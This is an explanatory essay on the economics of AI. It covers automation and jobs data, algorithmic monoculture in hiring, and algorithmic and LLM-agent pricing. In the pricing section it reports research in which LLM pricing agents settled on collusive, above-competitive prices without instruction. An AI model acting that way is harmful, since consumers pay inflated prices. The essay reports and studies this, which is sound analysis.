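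Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worried most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but barely cheaper. Suppose a call centre handles a million calls a year at $5 each, nearly all of it wages. If AI can do the job for $4.80 a call, the company switches. Workers lose most of $5 million in pay, and the $200,000 the company saves doesn't create much new work for them. If AI can do it for 50 cents a call, the company saves $4.5 million, and customers or owners have that much more to spend on other things.

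This argument and the layoff trap have different implications for highly productive AI. For Acemoglu and Restrepo, a very productive machine is less worrying than a so-so one, because the savings support jobs in other parts of the economy. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, customers have a limited amount to spend on the industry's products, so extra output lowers the price without raising total revenue. A study that tracked where firms' savings go could help decide between the two arguments.

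A worker's wage can also be higher than what society saves by replacing them. If a worker earns $30 an hour and their next-best job or free time is worth $20 an hour, a machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the employer $5, so the firm gains by replacing the worker. But the machine uses $25 worth of resources to free time worth $20, so society loses $5 an hour.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) is about the timing of automation. Installing machines takes resources now and pays off later, while displaced workers need time to retrain and find new work. Most of them can't borrow against their future wages, so in the meantime they have to cut back on food or fall behind on rent. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a firm spends $100 on automation that returns $106 next year. That is a sound investment for the firm, but a laid-off worker who can't get a loan might be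 willing to give up $120 next year to have $100 today. The firm bases its decision on the interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly that worker needs the money now. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that slower automation would make the economy more efficient, even for a government with no wish to redistribute income. Their argument doesn't require firms to lose sales, so the objections about a closed industry don't apply to it.

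### Jobs and hiring in late 2026

All these theories assume that firms replace workers on a large scale. The best evidence that this has begun concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or already does. After accounting for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in exposed jobs relative to other jobs. More experienced workers in the same jobs were unaffected.

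The Stanford study's August 2026 revision found a 19% gap in young people's employment between the jobs most exposed to AI and the rest. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and rose by about 10% in the others, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, and total employment differed little or not at all between more and less exposed occupations.

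According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek news report on the revision, the gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and allowed for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the cause. But the researchers say these patterns are descriptive and don't establish how much AI contributed. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP data do.

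Surveys of the whole workforce show less disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, since mass automation should shrink the most exposed occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' own summary, describes the labour market as mostly stable. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) notes that the change began before AI tools were common at work. Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reports that the lab was still finding no major unemployment from AI in June 2026.

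Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect on employment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, where it seemed most likely to show up. The graduates' unemployment rate didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure hadn't risen significantly either.

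These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are also a small part of the labour force, so even a large change among them might barely move a national average.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which puts the loss much higher. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million had the 2005 to 2019 trend continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report found that the 1.5 million missing workers had never been hired,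 rather than laid off.

The 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend line. If white-collar hiring would have slowed anyway, the real shortfall is smaller. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. RAISE US, a nonprofit that develops retraining programmes, counts Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

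Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts through August 2026, about 22% of the total. But these employers may also be restructuring for other reasons, and an announcement doesn't prove that AI now does the work.

Slower hiring also fits the idea of individually correct decisions better than mass layoffs would. Garrett, in *The Barrel-Shaped Workforce*, cites a survey in which 36% of 1,001 British businesses had cut entry-level roles in the past year. Yet none of the senior managers at Garrett's own discussions described deciding to stop hiring young people. They had paused recruitment while they worked out what AI would change, or given junior tasks to software. If enough employers do this, they may later struggle to find experienced staff, and so hurt themselves in a different way.

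### Productivity and lost demand

Output per worker hasn't jumped, as it would have if firms had already replaced a large share of their workers and were still producing as much. Furman sees signs that AI is raising productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which they mostly finished in June 2026. They found that most of the recent rise in productivity growth predates generative AI, that its effects on jobs were "small and somewhat mixed", and that most firms either weren't using AI or weren't using it very intensively.

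In the layoff trap, firms harm themselves only once they automate more than the joint optimum, which is 35% of positions in the example. If all seven firms had automated only 5%, they would all earn more by automating more together, and a pact to stay at 5% would lower their profits. Nobody knows where the joint optimum lies for a real industry.

None of these studies measured lost demand. A researcher would have to follow the people whom AI displaced or kept from being hired, find out what they earned instead and how much less they spent, and show that the automating firms sold less as a result. The payroll data don't show what happened to young people who never got a job in an exposed occupation. If most of them found similar pay elsewhere, η is close to 1 and there is almost no gap.

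The closest available figure is for wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations by how much people actually used Anthropic's Claude for them. It found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimated the lost labour income at $28 billion a year or more. By contrast, Business Today cites an analysis of job adverts by the recruitment site Indeed, which found that advertised pay rose faster in exposed occupations. The difference was 5.7% overall, but 2.4% after the analysts compared individual job titles over time and allowed for seniority.

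Even if Edlich and Slok are right, $28 billion is less than a tenth of a percent of American output, and some of it will have gone to owners who spent it. Furman estimates that data-centre construction and the rise in share prices that came with it have raised output by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. So far, AI seems to have added more to demand than it has taken away. This is little evidence for or against the model, because the model covers firms that use AI, whereas much of the boom's money has gone to firms that supply it. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched.

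The boom may also be hiding a problem that would show up if it ended. Furman estimates that losing both the investment and the share gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year, which is far from a recession. But IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports his fear that in a recession, companies might lay people off and then use AI instead of rehiring them. With many displaced workers looking for jobs at once, each would probably take longer to find one. The model's assumption of slow recovery would then be much more accurate than it is in an economy near full employment.

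## How can a more accurate algorithm make hiring worse when every employer uses it?

AI also affects who gets the jobs that employers do fill. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more than 90% of American employers use software to screen or rank applicants. Many of them buy it from the same few vendors. In 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

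Algorithmic monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make the same errors. The name comes from farming, where one pest can ruin a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when employers share an algorithm, hiring can get worse even without an unexpected event like a pest, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than people.

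### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can see exactly how much. A firm can have the candidates ranked by its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator. Or it can use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

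Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two equally unsuitable. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses an evaluator |
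|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| **This firm uses an evaluator** | 37.5% | 40.6% |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so using it is a dominant strategy. But when both firms use it, one of them hires the good candidate 80% of the time, compared with 81.25% when neither does.

The difference arises when the firm that hires first picks the wrong person, which happens 40% of the time with the algorithm and 50% of the time with an evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is the good candidate only half the time. A separate evaluator would find the good candidate 62.5% of the time, either by ranking them first (50%) or by ranking them just behind the person already hired (12.5%). The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but the second firm is less likely to correct them if it uses the same ranking.

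The firms together would do best if only one used the algorithm, since they would then hire the good candidate 85% of the time. But that arrangement wouldn't last, because the firm with the evaluator could raise its chance of hiring that candidate from 37.5% to 40% by switching to the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version. For any level of accuracy among human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would be right to choose whatever the other did, even though the two firms would hire better people if both used human evaluators. As with Braess's road, adding an option that each party prefers leaves the group worse off.

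The theorem needs two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on a list must still be better, on average, than the next one on it. Otherwise a firm would lose nothing by hiring from its rival's list. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves more good candidates available. In the example, the good candidate is still available 50% of the time after an evaluator's pick and 40% of the time after the algorithm's.

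A committee filling two posts could hire the top two names from one meeting, or hire the top name and meet again to rank the remaining candidates. When the condition about disagreement holds, the second meeting leads to a better hire on average, provided the new ranking is independent of the first.

These conditions hold in some standard statistical models of ranking but not all. The theorem always applies in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. It also applies when there are three candidates and the errors follow a bell curve. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In another well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

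### How much worse can it get?

The losses in the examples are small. In one case in the original paper, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, two firms' hires are worth about 4% less when both use the algorithm than when both rely on human judgment. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

The harm also depends on how accurate the algorithm is. In the worked example, suppose we vary how often the algorithm ranks the good candidate first and split the remaining cases evenly between second and third. Both firms will use it and do worse than they would with two evaluators only if it ranks the good candidate first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. Below that range, the algorithm isn't worth using for a firm whose rival already has it, and above it, the added accuracy more than makes up for the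 shared errors.

The model leaves out the cost of screening, which is a large part of why employers buy the software. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew an average of 2,404 applications each. At two minutes per application, reading them would take about 80 hours. If the good candidate in the example is worth $50,000 more than the others, the two firms together lose $625 by both using the algorithm, which is less than $8 for each hour of reading that one firm saves.

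*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this loss for any number of firms choosing among any number of shared and private rankings. In any Nash equilibrium, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. In the worked example, the best choice finds the good candidate 85% of the time, so the theorem guarantees at least 42.5%, and the firms actually reach 80%.

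The people firms hire in equilibrium are worth at least half as much in total as those they would hire under the best arrangement. When a firm's turn comes, an earlier firm may already have taken the person it would have hired under the best arrangement. If the people taken early account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half because it includes them. If they account for less, more than half of the best total lies in people who are still available when the firm that should hire them has its turn. Each firm could then get at least its share of that value, on average, by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

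In theory, firms can lose nearly half the value of their hires by settling on the wrong shared algorithm. Suppose ten firms hire from 1,024 candidates, one worth 1, another worth 0.8 and the rest worth nothing. The firms go in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left. They can use either of two shared rankings. The narrow ranking puts the best candidate first and shuffles everyone else, while the broad ranking puts both good candidates in its top ten, in random order. If every firm used the broad ranking, their hires would be worth 1.8 in total. If every firm uses the narrow one, each has a 10% chance of going first and getting the best candidate, and a firm that switched alone would do slightly worse on average. So they can all stay with the narrow ranking, and their hires are worth only about 1.0 in total. The firms share a single ranking in both cases, so the loss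 comes from which ranking they share.

The guarantee assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong one, which may not be true of a biased ranking. If the right order can be only half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth. If there is no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The theorem also assumes that nobody costs an employer more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for such people, and in that case sharing an algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss.

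### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without jobs?

Many critics of algorithmic monoculture worry less about employers than about applicants whom the same software rejects everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will miss out whether or not employers share an algorithm. Raghavan also co-wrote the original theorem, so he is partly limiting what others can conclude from his own work.

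They count the possibilities for two firms hiring one person each from candidates A, B and C. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six ways to rank the three, and C is not hired in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and C is not hired in 12 of them, so the chance is one in three in both cases. With separate algorithms, C can miss out without being last on either list. If one firm ranks the candidates A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B.

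The count treats every ranking as equally likely and assumes that every job gets filled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines what happens when firms all decide at the same time whom to interview. If they all interview the top scorers, they compete for the same people. When two firms offer their only opening to the same person, they fill only one of the two jobs, at least until someone searches again. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen, but see no evidence that separate algorithms would lead to much lower unemployment.

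Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the choice between shared and separate algorithms can affect who misses out. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the very bottom, a shared one would exclude an entire group, while separate ones biased against different groups might leave everyone some openings. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could never exclude an entire group, but separate ones could still do so by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is clearly worse.

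*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) argues that critics of shared algorithms have a better case on the quality of hiring. It shows that when many firms judge applicants independently, the market can hire as if every firm knew exactly how good each applicant was, because a strong applicant has many chances to get a high score from one of them. This holds even if each firm's own judgement is much less accurate than a shared algorithm's. It does require extreme errors to be rare, because otherwise the top scores reflect luck more than ability.

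However, one algorithm could pool those separate judgements. Suppose 25 firms each estimate an applicant's worth with a typical error of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a typical error of 0.1, and every firm could use that average. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a pooled algorithm hired the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But they doubt that anyone would build the pooled version, because it would require collecting the opinions of hiring managers at every firm, which is the work the algorithm was supposed to save.

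The objection they take most seriously is about learning. An algorithm that always picks whoever currently looks best never finds out that it underrates some people, and if every firm uses it, no firm finds out. They simulated firms that hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from each hire. Separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one, but a pooled one did better still. In practice, large platforms often try out uncertain options on purpose. Hiring also forces some experimentation, because two firms can't employ the same person, so most have to go further down the list.

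### What happened to applicants at 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers usually turned down applicants the model didn't recommend.

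The researchers measured how often every model rejected the same person. Some people would be rejected everywhere even if employers decided independently, so the researchers compared that rate with a baseline. For someone who applied to three positions, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models turned down about 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, the share would be roughly 3% (0.42⁴). Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is only about 21 people, but independent decisions would have left almost nobody without a recommendation.

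This happens partly because the company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. Forty-two models also served more than one employer, so if one of them rejected an applicant at one company, it would reject them at another.

For comparison, the researchers used an experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Some of these companies may have used screening software, but probably not from one vendor. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Overall, the results were consistent with companies making independent decisions.

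This comparison probably overstates the shared vendor's effect. Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and weaker ones are rejected more often even when employers decide independently. Suppose half of all applicants face a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half face 64%. The average is still 42%, but four independent employers would all reject the same person about 8% of the time, which is close to the 10% observed among real applicants. The researchers who studied those applicants had no measure of their quality, so they couldn't separate this explanation from the vendor's effect.

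The researchers could, however, test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and produced results for 939 people. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the vendor hadn't shut anyone out. But people apply for the jobs they want and can do. When the researchers looked only at positions linked to an applicant's own choices through other people's applications, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

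The records also show that an average across employers can hide disparities in individual positions. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which is well above that threshold. But when the researchers checked each position, about one in ten fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

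### Do different models make different mistakes?

Switching to another company's model may not give an employer a much more independent judgement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even when different companies had built them.

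They then had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for 30 real job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms had picked at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere, since an applicant's chance of being passed over by all 20 is 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and left out the other 75%.

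*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested models from ten providers and found that 17.3% of applicants were rejected everywhere, compared with 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to predict text. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. An employer couldn't detect this by auditing only its own model, because the rate also depends on the other employers' models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated which applicants got jobs when each firm could hire one person. The highest-rated applicants did worst when all the firms shared one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But they did best when firms used the latest model from each of five companies, rather than a random mix of older and newer ones. The latest models made more similar mistakes, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. The ratings came from people, who scored only 30 of the résumés, and the models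 date from 2024 or earlier.

People who got jobs were better off when every firm used the same model, because they tended to get offers from several firms and could choose the one they liked most. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This smaller gap favours applicants who have little time to apply.

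So the same market can look worse or better depending on what a researcher measures. The pymetrics study measures how often the same person is turned down at the first stage, and has no data on whom employers hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is about the average quality of the people hired, and in their model two people get jobs whichever rankings the firms use. The field evidence therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem. To test it, a researcher would need to compare new employees' performance at firms that shared a vendor and at similar firms that didn't.

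Repeated rejection matters to an applicant even if someone else gets the job. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its system had rejected him between 80 and 100 times because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across employers, so a court can judge the tools once for everyone.

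Workday disputes that there is one system to judge. In court filings of 10 November, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the tools itself. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. But the case is about unlawful discrimination. If the same software rejected someone everywhere for a reason unrelated to race, age, disability or another protected trait, American discrimination law would generally offer them no remedy.

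## What happens to a market when its buyers and sellers each hand decisions to algorithms?

Sellers who let software set their prices may compete less with one another. It is lawful and sensible for a shop to install a pricing program to earn as much as possible. But if its rivals do the same, prices can settle well above the competitive level without anyone agreeing to raise them. Customers then pay more and sellers profit, so the sellers, unlike the firms in the layoff trap, have no reason to look for a way out.

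### How programs learn not to undercut

When two firms sell similar products, each can win customers by charging a little less, so prices fall until another cut wouldn't pay. Firms have traditionally avoided this by secretly agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal in most countries. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could keep prices high without an agreement.

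The simulation had two firms whose products each cost 1 unit of money to make. If that unit is $1 and there are 1,000 potential customers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and each firm earns about $223 a round. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn about $337 a round from each.

Each firm left its price to a program that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The program could choose among 15 prices and stored what both firms had charged in the last round, which makes 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate of the profit from the current and later rounds. After each round, it moved the estimate for the price it had just charged 15% of the way toward the sum of the profit it had just made and 95% of the highest estimate for the new situation. It chose prices at random at first and gradually settled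 on those with the highest estimates. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate.

On average over 1,000 runs, profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or about $320 per firm in the dollar version. With other learning settings, the figure ranged from 70% to 90%.

Undercutting still paid in the short run. A firm that dropped its price to $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.92 would earn about $412 in that round, $75 more than before. But if the cut sent both firms back to the competitive price for even one round, the firm would lose $114. To test whether the programs had learned to respond to price cuts in a similar way, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program lowered its price to about $1.54 in the next round, regardless of the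 size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's total profit by 3 to 4%, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Economists call this response a punishment, and high prices depended on it. The gain dropped from 85% to as little as 16% when the programs gave little weight to future profits, and it was also small when they had no memory of the previous round. Adding sellers reduced the gain to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

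At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if a shop changed its prices every hour. Prices started rising much earlier.

The result also depends on the program and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can get close to the monopoly level even when neither seller's program can punish the other, so a regulator who searched the code for threats would not find any.

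### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so researchers can see what happened when AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first field study of how such software affects competition. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the study's methods and results in an article of the same name.

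No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station behaved. They tracked how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil costs and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest shifts within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

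A change in a station's local market could both lead it to buy the software and affect its margins (the difference between the price and the cost of the fuel). The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than local conditions. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

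Higher margins could come from weaker competition or from software that is better at judging what drivers will pay. Better judgement should also raise margins at stations with no nearby rival, but margins rose only at stations that had rivals, which suggests that competition weakened.

In places with just two or three stations, margins didn't rise when only some of the stations adopted the software. When all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in places where none had. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise adds 3.2 cents, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Drivers are therefore harmed when the last station installs the software, although that station is only doing what its neighbours have already done. Stations in these places also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase.

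This fits Calvano and colleagues' simulation well, but the researchers inferred who had the software and couldn't tell whether rivals used the same product. They know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company behaved anticompetitively. They also assume that a brand's headquarters didn't change anything else that affected margins at the same time.

Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* tracks which algorithm each Swedish petrol station used between 2021 and 2023. The handful that used AI changed their prices far more often after adopting it, but their margins were on average somewhat lower.

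Prices have fallen in online shops too. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that prices across their markets fell by almost 10%. The tools' makers then added a "resetting" feature, which regularly raises a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. The study found that this works, so it can help end a price war that the tools started.

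### Language models as sellers

Firms can now ask a language model to set prices, and it doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice because its training data already covers competition. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which such agents reached high prices without being told to collude. The experimenters also inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's written reasoning and reran the simulation from that point. Prices came out higher, which suggests the reasoning affects the price. Small changes in the instructions also made a large difference.

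In most of these experiments the sellers were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
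| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, as did having more than three sellers. Model size was the exception, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Sellers in real markets vary, so the 22% is probably too high for many markets, but firms that buy the same agent and give it the same goal would resemble the top row.

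Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. Agents that received the full history of their rivals' prices and chose one price every round kept prices high, even with identical products. Agents that received a summary of past results, and only occasionally updated the range their prices were drawn from, moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. When one agent of each kind competed, they sometimes settled into a pattern in which one set a high price, the other stayed just below it, and the first occasionally dropped its price to win back customers.

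Both kinds of language-model agent earned more than their rivals when competing against ordinary learning programs. Those that used summaries did so by charging less. A seller therefore has a reason to switch to a language model even if it expects tough competition. The effect on customers may depend on whether the agent uses summaries, a technical choice that nobody at the firm thought of as a decision about competition.

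### Shared software for setting rents

The programs in these experiments learned separately, but landlords in the United States have used software from one company, RealPage, that recommends a rent for each available flat every day. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, arguing that competing landlords gave it private data about their rents and leases, which it used in its recommendations to push rents up. RealPage says its use of anonymised private data has led to lower rents and fewer empty flats, because the rents people pay are typically lower than the advertised ones.

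RealPage and the Department of Justice settled in November 2025. The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, but must now train its software only on private data that is at least a year old. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage also may not survey landlords for such information or help them discuss pricing strategies. A judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, but that state is still pursuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

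Renters sued as well. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who also deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the payments will take into account estimated overcharges of 2 to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month. But no court has ruled on whether landlords overcharged anyone, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue.

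Using the same pricing program as a competitor is not illegal in itself. Las Vegas hotel customers sued in 2023, claiming that the hotels had used the same revenue-management software to keep prices high. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the software licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, because the test is whether rivals communicated.

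The RealPage settlement likewise restricts the use of private data but leaves landlords free to use a common program. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the deal a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

Evidence from other markets is mixed on whether restricting data limits price increases. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, unequal access to data on rivals cut the price increase from 22% to 7%, which suggests that restrictions can help. But German petrol prices are public, so a rule about private data would not have helped drivers there. The think tank ITIF (2025) argues for judging data sharing case by case, since it can also help small sellers and save customers time searching.

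Some legislators have gone further than the courts. California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have restricted it. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), a later settlement with another landlord, also defines private data broadly, covering property-specific information from the past, present or future that someone could reasonably use to work out rents, supply or demand.

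### Selling because everyone else is selling

Pricing programs can keep a market too calm. Trading rules can do the opposite, as investors found in October 1987.

Many American pension funds wanted to profit from rising share prices while limiting their losses, and portfolio insurance offered a way to do both. A computer model told the fund to sell some of its shares, or contracts tied to share prices, whenever the market fell, and to buy them back when it rose. No insurer covered the losses, so the strategy worked only if the fund could find buyers at a reasonable price when it had to sell.

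Suppose a fund follows the model's rule of selling 2% of its shares for every 1% the market falls. If the fund has $100 million in shares, it sells about $20 million during a 10% fall, which barely affects the market. But if funds with a combined $60 billion in shares follow the same rule, they sell about $12 billion.

When funds follow a rule to sell as prices fall, their sales push prices down further and trigger more selling. Suppose each 1% fall triggers $1.2 billion of sales. If it takes $2.4 billion of sales to lower the market by 1%, the first 1% fall causes another of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the market is about 2% lower. If it takes only $1.2 billion, each fall causes another just as large, and the selling stops only when other buyers step in or the funds abandon the rule.

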